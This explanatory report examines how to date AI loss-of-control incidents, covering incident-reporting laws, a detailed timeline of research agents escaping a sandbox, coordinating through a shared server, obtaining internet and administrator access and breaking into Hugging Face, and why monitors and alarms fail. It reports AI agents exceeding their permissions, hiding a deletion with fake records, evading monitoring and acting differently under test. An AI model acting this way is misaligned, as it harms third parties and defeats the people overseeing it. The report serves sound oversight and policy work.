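California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of the most computationally expensive models and requires them to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

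- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or removes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

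The act does not define loss of control. In the third case, control may have been lost months before the reporting duty applies, because the duty depends on an injury. The fourth case requires no injury and is the most likely to cover a rogue deployment that has not yet harmed anyone.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no company has had to report under it yet. Its final version largely follows California's definitions but allows only 72 hours to report an incident. When the 72 hours start depends on what the developer knows. Under the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, they started when a developer learned of an incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December, her office said the 72 hours run from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. A company may hold a reasonable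 belief for some time before it determines anything, and its lawyers could prolong that time.

The EU has two sets of rules. Article 73 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or in critical infrastructure. Providers must report serious incidents, which are those that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A provider must report once it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It normally has at most 15 days after becoming aware of the incident, but only 10 for a death and two for disruption of critical infrastructure. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the main rules for high-risk systems.

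Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show how they comply, gives signatories two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including a model copying its own weights elsewhere), 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. These periods run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which is much closer to what this report calls the attribution date than to the detection date.

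Suppose that, in the hospital case, one of the patients who missed treatment on 12 March died, that the agent runs on a model covered by all these rules, and that the developer first hears of the matter on 25 March, when the investigator reads the transcripts. New York's deadline would be 28 March. The Code's would be 4 April for the death and 30 March for the escaped copy. California's would be 9 April, or 26 March if the missing copy posed an imminent risk to life. None of these deadlines would be counted from 16 March, when the technician found a strange account, because the technician worked for the hospital and suspected a human hacker.

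These deadlines run from discovery, so calculating them doesn't require knowing about the stored passwords of 2 March. Starting from discovery makes sense because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, and investigators may still be arguing about the onset when the report is due. Anthropic's earliest incident happened in April. Whether or not any law required a report, a 15-day period counted from then would have expired about two months before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report.

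When a reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company that looks less carefully gets more time. Two developers whose models begin to misbehave on the same day may have deadlines months apart, and both can comply with the law. California partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. The date of discovery is also open to argument, since a company might notice a fault and conclude only three weeks later that it meets the legal definition.

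Lawmakers ask for the date of the incident itself, separately from setting the reporting deadline. California's reporting form has to include the date of the critical safety incident, though the act does not specify whether this means the first misbehaviour, the loss of control or the injury. The Code of Practice is more helpful because it calls for the start and end dates, or best approximations if the exact dates are unclear, along with the chain of events. Companies must update their reports at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident. A developer could therefore move the start date from 12 March back to 2 March as it learned more, without changing whether its first report was on time.

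The public may not see the dates in incident reports filed with California. The state exempts these reports from its public records law, and the annual summaries that its Office of Emergency Services will publish from 2027 will be anonymous and aggregated. Unless a company chooses to publish more, the best-documented starting dates may stay in government files, while the incident databases continue to record when the news came out.

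| Source | Unit of record | Preferred date | Fallback | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | A specific harmful or nearly harmful event | The harmful event, or the first harm in an ongoing episode | The start of a bounded series, then a legal filing or inquiry, then the first public report, then the main source's publication date | General trends, and most dangers that a built-in safeguard stopped |
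| OECD monitor | A group of news articles | No stated rule; in practice, close to the news coverage | None stated | Harms without news coverage, and links between an event and later articles about it |
| Loss of Control Observatory | One or more posts on X about the same behaviour | No stated rule; apparently the date of the post | None stated | Behaviour that no user notices or shares |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Discovery, for the deadline; the report also gives the incident's date | None for an unknown incident date | Most losses of control that injure nobody |
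| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A critical safety incident | When the developer learns of or determines the incident | Reasonable belief, in the bill passed in 2025 | Incidents that the developer has not recognised |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | A serious incident | Awareness of the incident under Article 73, or of the model's involvement under the Code | Best approximations of the start and end dates, under the Code | Slow loss of influence without one of the listed harms |

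## When did OpenAI lose control in the Hugging Face incident?

OpenAI has published times to the minute for much of what led to the attack on Hugging Face. Its technical report, released on 26 August 2026, ends with a table of about seventy events, from an agent writing a file in April to staff deleting an account in July. Careful readers of this table could still disagree by almost three months about when OpenAI lost control, because it lost control of several things at different times.

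### What the agents did

In the spring, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. For many tasks, it intended each agent to work in a sandbox with no access to the internet or contact with other agents. The agents could still install software from Artifactory, a server inside OpenAI's research network, and they shared one set of credentials for it.

On 8 May an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on documents in Google Drive. The agent had no way to open them, though OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. It tried to make the Artifactory server fetch the documents, but failed and left a file on the server in the process. On 12 May another agent, which needed a missing protein database file, left a note on Artifactory asking for someone to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so the server became a message board.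 By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through it.

In late June, agents working on the hacking test ExploitGym gave themselves administrator rights on the server. Agent activity overloaded it on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt the server, which also wiped the message board, and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet within about a day and soon had a new message board. They found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and used them between 11 and 13 July to get into Hugging Face's own systems, where they ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories.

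Hugging Face cut the intruders off on 13 July without knowing whose agents they were, and announced the attack on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some Hugging Face credentials it had found among files that its own agents had stored. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts, from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because its attacker had used them. OpenAI realised from this that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

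### The chronology

These events come from OpenAI's technical report, which gives times in UTC. The last column shows which kind of date each event could supply.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 April | Agents write a first unplanned file to Artifactory | Onset date, on the earliest reading |
| 8 May | An agent tries to get round the internet block and fails | Onset date, in the report's narrative |
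| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | Onset date for the message board, and a crossing date because OpenAI meant the agents to be isolated |
| About 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory, and an internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access | Crossing date and first detection date |
| 26 June | Agents obtain administrator access to Artifactory | Crossing date |
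| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace the activity to ExploitGym and let the run continue | Detection date, and attribution date for the activity inside OpenAI |
| 4–6 July | Artifactory goes down; staff discover the administrator-level break-in and rebuild the server | Harm date for OpenAI's own service, and detection date for the break-in |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access | Second crossing of the same boundary |
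| 9 July | Agents run commands in an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had put online | First harm date outside OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Harm date for Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | Disclosure date for the attack |
| 19 July | Another alert leads staff to stop the ExploitGym runs | Detection date for the activity that led to the shutdown |
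| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack | Attribution date for the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible | Disclosure date for the cause |

The narrative in OpenAI's report starts on 8 May, but its table starts on 20 April, with a file that OpenAI describes as the earliest confirmed write to that server in 2026. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. It may have had little to narrate about the April file, since it gives no task or purpose for it. There may also have been an earlier write, so a date based on the earliest confirmed one partly depends on how far back investigators can look in the logs.

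OpenAI's table leaves out the internal team's observation in late May and the alert of 27 June, which appear only in the narrative. Anyone who used the table alone would conclude that staff first reacted on 5 July.

The published record does not identify a time after which OpenAI could no longer have stopped its agents, although Hugging Face could not make a file secret again once agents had copied it.

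### How long did detection take?

The detection lag depends on the choice of both dates. The figures below are in days.

| Starting point | To the internal team's observation, about 26 May | To the alert of 27 June | To the alert of 19 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unplanned file, 20 April | 36 | 68 | 90 |
| Failed attempt to reach the internet, 8 May | 18 | 50 | 72 |
| First message, 12 May | 14 | 46 | 68 |
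| First internet access through Artifactory, 26 May | About 0 | 32 | 54 |
| Administrator access, 26 June | – | 1 | 23 |
| Renewed internet access, 8 July | – | – | 11 |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, 11 July | – | – | 8 |

Around 26 May, the earliest detection date, OpenAI staff noticed that agents were breaking rules inside the company. About 46 days later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI did not learn of the breach until July, a week after it happened.

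Who noticed also matters. On 27 June the responders worked out that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response were not aware of the message board or the importance of the messages. They repaired the server as they would after an ordinary break-in, and testing resumed.

*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI's judgement varies slightly between two documents it published on the same day. The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says that they "should have".

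Hugging Face detected the intrusion much faster than OpenAI did. Agents first extracted secrets from one of Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, and their last recorded action was at 14:14 on 13 July, so the company took less than two and a half days to detect them. The intrusion was easier for Hugging Face to recognize because a stranger reading secrets from a production server is plainly an attack, whereas OpenAI's staff were watching agents they had asked to hack things.

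Weekends may have played a part too. OpenAI's alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, as did the worst of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI doesn't mention this as a cause, but Hugging Face's repairs included making sure that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

### Why each account begins on a different day

OpenAI alone has offered five starting dates. According to Willison, its Black Hat talk began with a training run that started on 7 May. The blog post's timeline begins with the note of 12 May. The technical report's table starts on 20 April and its narrative on 8 May, but a later passage states that "the relevant events began on July 8". The dates mark different events, such as the agents' first odd use of the server, their first communication, or the start of the chain of events leading to Hugging Face.

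Hugging Face could see much less. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company wrote only that the intruder had moved through its systems "over a weekend", meaning 11 and 12 July. Its detailed timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July. According to the summary reprinted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, the timeline covers actions from 02:28 UTC on 9 July, 26 hours after the agents had regained internet access. Hugging Face had matched its own records with logs retrieved from the agents' base of operations, the application on Modal, so it could not see what had happened inside OpenAI before the agents reached Modal.

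*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by the IT company noze, gives the number of actions for each day. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 of the 17,613 actions, and the agents first broke into Hugging Face's production servers on the same day. Dating the attack by its busiest day or by the first break-in therefore gives the same date. But 4,914 actions, more than a quarter, took place on 9 and 10 July, before the break-in.

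The apparent start of the incident moved earlier as new accounts came out. A reader of Hugging Face's first announcement would have chosen 11 July, and on 29 July Fortune (2026) still placed the hack in early July. Hugging Face's timeline moved the start to 9 July, the Black Hat talk to early May, and the technical report to 20 April. In the 41 days from 16 July to 26 August, the apparent start moved back by 82 days.

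The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* gives 11 July as the incident date. Its editors say they inferred this from Hugging Face's account of the weekend before the announcement. OpenAI's table later supported the inference, listing the first extraction of secrets at 04:38 UTC that day. But it was still 21:38 on 10 July in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, so the date depends on the time zone even when the event is timed to the minute.

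As a general rule, the editors date a continuing episode from its first harm, which could put the date before 11 July. The agents had already broken into the Modal customer's application on 9 July. OpenAI's server had gone down on 4 July, and the record lists OpenAI among the parties harmed. The database's presumption against failures confined to testing is a reason to ignore the outage, but it doesn't cover the break-in. 11 July is therefore best read as the date of the main harm.

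The entry in the OECD's monitor, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, is dated 21 July, when OpenAI's announcement made the news. The entry's AI-generated explanation cites a "failure in control and containment". Taking the entry's date as the date of that failure would place the loss of control two days after staff had begun to shut the agents down.

### The case for a sharp breach in July

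Several facts support OpenAI's choice of 8 July. When staff rebuilt Artifactory, they closed the known routes to administrator access, removed the shared credentials and accidentally erased the message board. At 12:56 UTC on 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new server failed. The agents that got out on 8 July had to find a different weakness, and the message board they set up that day worked differently from the old one. OpenAI also says it has no evidence linking the agents' use of Hugging Face in May to the July attack.

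On this view, events in May and June showed that the sandbox was weak, but the incident itself began when agents got out of the rebuilt sandbox. On 11 and 12 July, the agents went from running code on one Hugging Face server to having administrative access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers called the incident the first real case of the loss of control that researchers had long worried about. It looks much more like the escapes described in the discrete-failure account than like a gradual loss of influence.

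The agents had already crossed the same boundary before 8 July, which weakens the case for that date. They first reached the internet through Artifactory on 26 May. They had also used other people's accounts before. On 13 May an agent that did have permission to browse the web used somebody's exposed Hugging Face credentials to look for a file, and on 26 May agents used such credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face and write to it. OpenAI may be right that this was unconnected to the later attack, but agents were already acting on Hugging Face's platform without permission six weeks before they broke into its servers.

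Using a leaked password to search for a file is much less serious than taking over production servers. This difference supports the July reading, and suggests 11 July is a better date for the breach than 8 July. But the agents had been breaking the rules for weeks, so the date depends on how serious their behaviour was.

### The case for a loss that began in the spring

Staff removed the agents' message board on 5 July but kept a model that had already trained with access to it. Wiping the server did not change what the models had learned. According to Willison's timeline, OpenAI began training a new, "highly persistent" model on 11 June, with access to Artifactory and to the messages that earlier agents had left there. OpenAI confirms that the agents that built the July message board came from a model trained while the old board and internet access were available.

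OpenAI later searched the model's training records for similar behaviour. In one training run, agents became more likely to probe and exploit the systems around them, and some were rewarded for it, which made the behaviour more likely to recur. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but more serious forms, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. These changes were gradual, and no single day stands out.

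In both months, agents also looked for a way round the restrictions when they could not do the work as intended, and they had more success in July. In May they lacked a document or a file. In July many had ExploitGym tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

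People at OpenAI had several chances to step in. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, trace the missed opportunities back to the internal team's observation in late May. The AI Incident Database also includes a New York Times report that top executives ignored two employees who had warned them about security months before the incident. The decision of 27 June is the hardest to attribute to ignorance, because the responders had identified both the evaluation and the message board before they advised letting the run continue.

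That decision could matter legally. Schneier asked why nobody was charging OpenAI under the main US computer crime statute, and compared the attack with the Morris worm, an experimental program that spread across the early internet in 1988. A reader of his blog replied that intent would be hard to prove, and that OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness. Both wrote in early August, before the public knew about the June alert. If the legal question is recklessness, what staff understood on 27 June may matter more than what the agents did on 11 July.

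Still, "tolerated" is too strong a word for much of this, because tolerating something requires understanding and accepting it. The on-call staff accepted only one run on one day, and OpenAI's leaders apparently did not know what was happening. The rising trends are also partly a product of hindsight, because OpenAI found them by reviewing old training runs with monitors it had improved after learning from the incident.

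The two readings differ most over whether the events of July would have happened without those of May and June. If OpenAI had trained the same model on a server with no message board, and its agents had still attacked Hugging Face, the earlier events would only be background. OpenAI thinks that training reinforced a habit of improvised collaboration, which probably made the message board a more obvious idea to the agents. That favours the longer reading, but a probable contribution doesn't show that the events of July depended on the earlier ones. METR and Redwood Research's inquiry can't settle the question because it didn't cover the events in training.

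### Could OpenAI still stop its agents?

OpenAI could have halted the runs at any time before 19 July, as far as the published record shows. Staff took Artifactory offline on 5 July, within a day of the outage, and stopped the ExploitGym runs two weeks later. Bengio and colleagues count something as loss of control only if regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and by that standard OpenAI never lost control. OpenAI seems to agree, since its blog post refers to models reaching a level that "could allow for real loss of control".

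But an off switch helps only if someone knows there is a reason to use it. From 11 to 13 July, nobody at OpenAI knew that the agents were inside another company's servers, and Hugging Face ended the intrusion. In Barrett and colleagues' terms, the feedback loop had failed because the people who could shut the agents down were mistaken about what was happening. The EU Code defines loss of control as losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. This definition is harder to apply because OpenAI could shut its models down but had not been able to direct them reliably since May.

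The answer is more precise when the question is about control of one specific thing, such as the agents' access to the internet through Artifactory. An attempt to get that access failed on 8 May and another succeeded on 26 May, so OpenAI lost control of it at some point in those 18 days. OpenAI regained control on 5 July by taking the server offline. The last evidence that this block was working is three failed attempts at 12:56 UTC on 6 July. The agents were on the internet again at 00:06 on 8 July, so OpenAI lost control a second time at some point in those roughly 35 hours. Both intervals assume that the failed attempts were a fair test of the block, but an agent that tried another route might have got through earlier.

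Hugging Face's loss of control over its servers is easier to date. It began no later than 16:07 UTC on 11 July, when an agent first ran a command on one of the servers. The last recorded action came 46 hours later.

OpenAI came closest to losing the ability to stop its agents on 19 July, the day it stopped them. A monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud systems, including credentials for that tool. By 16:00 they had complete control of the machine that Artifactory ran on. At 17:34 an agent finally solved one of the assigned ExploitGym tasks, and three minutes later staff began to stop the runs. For almost three hours before that, the agents may have had the means to try to silence the monitoring tool or resist the shutdown, but nothing in OpenAI's table shows them using the stolen credentials to do either.

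The end of the incident is as hard to date as its beginning. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using that family of models was shut down, and on 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version from the same family, which had little traffic.

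## Can alarms set in advance catch the moment?

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, but staff let the run continue. Apparently no rule required them to stop it. A tripwire is a condition set in advance that raises an alarm or forces a response when it is met. To build one, a company has to decide what to measure, what reading is too high, who gets the alert and what they must then do.

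*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI settled all four in August. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, roughly a word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and whatever reasoning is available. A likely violation of a critical security boundary triggers the highest-priority alert, which pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when staff needed a reason to stop the run.

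It also helps to state the boundary as a rule that the agent can break. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" in their prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". Anthropic's own incidents involved the second wording. An agent that gets online after reading that wording has found a mistake in the prompt but hasn't disobeyed it. If the prompt forbids internet access, the first connection is a violation that can be dated.

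### Actions, capabilities and trends

Some alarms watch for particular actions. Anthropic now runs a classifier, a program that sorts behaviour into categories, on tests of its unreleased models. When the classifier flags an attempt to escape the test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A security alert of this kind went off at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, when a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The model was working on a test that a configuration mistake had made impossible to solve.

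Alarms on individual actions give precise times, but they can miss harm that builds up over a long run. Reading a settings file, testing a connection and installing a package are ordinary steps, yet together they may be an attempt to leave a sandbox. OpenAI describes a model that spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox so that it could post to the code-sharing site GitHub, where earlier models had given up. OpenAI concluded that monitoring has to follow the whole run. An alarm based on the whole run gives a less informative time, because it goes off only when the pattern becomes clear, which might be at the fortieth step rather than the first.

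A capability alarm goes off when tests suggest that a model could do something dangerous, whether or not it has tried. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. In response, it began monitoring all use of Astra with tools, which it had previously required only for training and evaluations. The date records when OpenAI reached its conclusion, but Astra may have had the ability for some time before that.

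Trends are harder to catch because no single reading has to be alarming. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic noticed that the model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from a copy saved before the model had learned these habits. The saved copies therefore place the onset within about three days. A gradual change in a government or an economy can't be dated this way, because there are no saved copies to compare.

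### Seven indicators and five levels

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues base their warning system for loss of control on Cold War intelligence work, in which analysts listed what an enemy would probably do before an attack and then watched for it. They call a worrying behaviour on the list an indicator, and documented evidence that it has occurred an indication. Their seven indicators are:

- scheming, or covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned;
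- manipulation, including exploiting vulnerable users and settings with weak oversight;
- deception, or systematically creating false beliefs in people;
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown or correction;
- unauthorised resource acquisition, such as taking network access or permissions that nobody granted;
- goal misgeneralisation, or competently pursuing an unintended goal that produced the right results in training;
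- model and behaviour drift, in which alignment gradually gets worse during use.

They then define a baseline and five warning levels.

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | Consistent patterns across deployments, two or more indicators in one system or context, or indications that grow more frequent or sophisticated |
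| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm; or systems that actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms and corrective measures fail while harm occurs at scale; or an AI system pursues misaligned goals autonomously, with effects that spread through connected systems |

In August 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology placed the incidents reported by Hugging Face and OpenAI, by Anthropic, and by UK AISI at Level 2. It reasoned that the behaviour had moved from tests into real systems and that the incidents shared one indicator, unauthorised resource acquisition.

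The published criteria seem to support a higher level. The Institute itself found two indicators in the Hugging Face case, which is enough for Level 3. It found three in UK AISI's case, where an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. Having three indicators in a single case meets one of the criteria for Level 4, although the volunteer refused the code and UK AISI found no evidence of harm. The wording doesn't make clear whether a case must meet all of those criteria or only one.

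In 2025, a coding agent wiped a production database. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, it also created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that nobody could undo it. They count deception, self-preservation and scheming in this case, which also involved concealment and harm. Whether the case means that AI reached Level 4 in 2025 depends on how many criteria from the group must be met. Someone who requires only one would say it did, while someone who requires all of them would point out that such incidents were not yet widespread.

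In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, who co-wrote the scheme, says that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people could, in theory, still reverse the loss. Counting indicators doesn't settle this, because a case can show three of them and still be easy to reverse, as when a company has a good backup. The levels give officials a common vocabulary for how worrying the evidence is, but they are not yet a tripwire. Two careful readers can assign different levels to the same facts, and the scheme leaves the detailed responses to later publications.

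### How fast can a developer stop a model?

In November 2026 OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from training to public release. One is a central system that tracks models working in its research infrastructure and can stop them. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system fails, so an agent could not keep itself running by crashing it. Training takes place without an internet connection. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), adds that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

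The 35 seconds start when somebody decides to intervene. Under OpenAI's August rules, an alert may take up to 30 minutes to go out after the monitoring system detects something worrying, and staff have another 30 minutes to judge it. If those rules still apply, about an hour could pass between detection and the halt, even if everyone meets the targets. That is much faster than on 19 July, when five and a half hours passed between the alert and the start of the shutdown. But none of these limits covers the time before monitoring detects anything. Halting a model's output also doesn't recover a stolen file or stop a program the model has already started on somebody else's computer.

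Other organisations have made similar changes. Anthropic asks partners who test its unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards to monitor each run continuously and end it if the model goes outside the permitted scope. UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its own incident. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that most evaluations resumed around the start of October, with real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

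OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Training would stop unless the developer could give evidence that it was safe to continue, whereas an alarm lets training continue until something goes wrong.

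All this takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much as the monitored models use to produce their output.

### How long does an alarm have to wait?

An alarm on a forbidden action can go off at the first attempt, but an alarm on a trend has to wait until chance is an unlikely explanation. A trend alarm that reacts too soon produces many false alarms, and one that waits too long goes off too late to prevent harm. The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test, which adds up small deviations until their total passes a limit, makes this trade-off explicit.

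Suppose a company records the share of each day's runs in which an agent probes its sandbox. The share is usually 2 per cent, with a standard deviation (the typical day-to-day variation) of 0.5 percentage points. The company wants to detect a lasting rise to 2.5 per cent, a shift of one standard deviation. Each day, it works out how many standard deviations the reading is above 2 per cent, subtracts 0.5, and adds the result to a running total, which it resets to zero if it falls below zero. Readings of 2.6, 2.15 and 2.8 per cent are 1.2, 0.3 and 1.6 standard deviations above normal, so the total, starting from zero, goes to 0.7, then 0.5, then 1.6.

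Until the shift, each day takes half a point off the total on average, which keeps it near zero. After the shift, each day adds half a point on average. The company sets the limit at ln(*A*), the natural logarithm of the average number of days it wants between false alarms. If *A* is 1,000 days, the limit is about 6.9, and a total growing by half a point a day reaches it in about 14 days.

The general formula is

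delay ≈ ln(*A*) / *I*,

where *I* is the information gained per observation, or how strongly an average new reading favours the idea that something has changed. For a shift of μ standard deviations, *I* is μ²/2. A shift of 0.3 standard deviations, from 2 to 2.15 per cent, yields only 0.045 a day and takes about 150 days to detect. The shift is less than a third as large but takes eleven times as long to find, because the information depends on its square.

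The calculation assumes that the readings are independent and normally distributed. The company must know their usual average and variation, and it must choose in advance what size of shift to look for. The shift must happen all at once and persist. The formula is rough unless false alarms are extremely rare, and in this example it overstates the delay. The table compares the formula with a more exact approximation.

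| Average time between false alarms | Size of shift, in standard deviations | Delay by the formula | Delay by the more exact approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 1 | 14 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 days | 0.3 | 150 days | 65 days |
| 1,000,000 days | 1 | 28 days | 24 days |
| 1,000,000 days | 0.3 | 310 days | 220 days |

A company could easily have 1,000 monitors running at once. If each averages one false alarm every 1,000 days, staff get about one a day. To cut that to one every 1,000 days for the whole company, each monitor has to average a million days between false alarms.

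Better statistics can't remove the delay. For a sudden shift of known size, no test with the same false alarm rate has a shorter worst-case delay than this one. Hourly readings may not help much either, since each would cover fewer runs and be noisier. To shorten the delay, the company would need to observe more runs or measure something that changes more sharply when agents start to misbehave.

A slow drift is harder to detect than a sudden shift because the early readings hardly differ from normal ones. Suppose the monitored share rises by a hundredth of a standard deviation each day. The reading on the tenth day carries only a hundredth of the information that a full shift of one standard deviation would give.

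Even after the alarm has gone off, the drift is hard to date. A drift that started on 1 March would reach 0.75 standard deviations on 15 May, and so would one that started on 16 March and rose a quarter faster. The two never differ by more than 0.15 standard deviations, and 75 days of readings would typically give odds of only about 1.3 to 1 in favour of the true one. The company would know that something had changed but not in which half of March the change began.

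### Why do alarms fail?

The simplest reason an alarm set in advance can miss the moment is that nobody is measuring the right thing. Before the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on what it considered its riskiest work and did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but generally only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. It says its security work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners, where its incidents happened.

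An alarm can also become less sensitive without anyone changing it. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected. Newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning and are better at omitting things from their written reasoning when told to, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning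 as they become more intelligent.

This makes it risky to read a trend from the number of alerts. If a company gets half as many alerts after switching to a new model, the model may be better behaved, or the monitor may be missing more. To find out which, staff would have to test the monitor on known examples of misbehaviour by the new model.

An alarm can also miss a slow drift if its threshold moves with the readings. To avoid adjusting the alarm by hand, a company might compare each day's reading with the average of the previous 30 days. With the slow drift described above, that average rises along with the readings, and the gap between them never exceeds about 0.16 standard deviations. After a year, the share of runs that probe the sandbox would have risen from 2 to 3.8 per cent, but the day's reading would be less than 0.1 percentage points above the 30-day average.

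When an alarm does go off, staff may dismiss it. Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some of its automated warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use longer than they should have. It is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. Real warnings are easy to dismiss when most alerts are false. Suppose 100,000 runs include five real escapes, and a monitor flags all five along with 1 per cent of the harmless runs. Reviewers then receive about 1,005 alerts, of which 1,000 are false, so they will come to expect each new alert to be false and will nearly always be right.

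Making the monitor less sensitive reduces this burden, but the monitor then misses more. UK AISI repeatedly adjusted a monitor that detects cheating to cut false positives, so it treats its counts as lower bounds.

### When a model suspects a test

Capability and safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them roughly as it would elsewhere. UK AISI's December findings include cases in which models changed their behaviour depending on whether anyone was monitoring them. A forum post by cheema (2026), *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes related figures from Anthropic. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, an automated review linked the model's awareness that it might be in a test to a specific choice it made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. According to the post, Anthropic gives little indication of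 the direction or size of this awareness's effect on behaviour, which people would need to know to correct the test results.

As in Bostrom's treacherous turn, a model may behave well in a test but not in ordinary use, so an alarm may fail to go off even though the model is dangerous. Models also help build the tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* notes that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex helped debug the systems used to evaluate them, which would give a misaligned model an opportunity to sabotage those systems.

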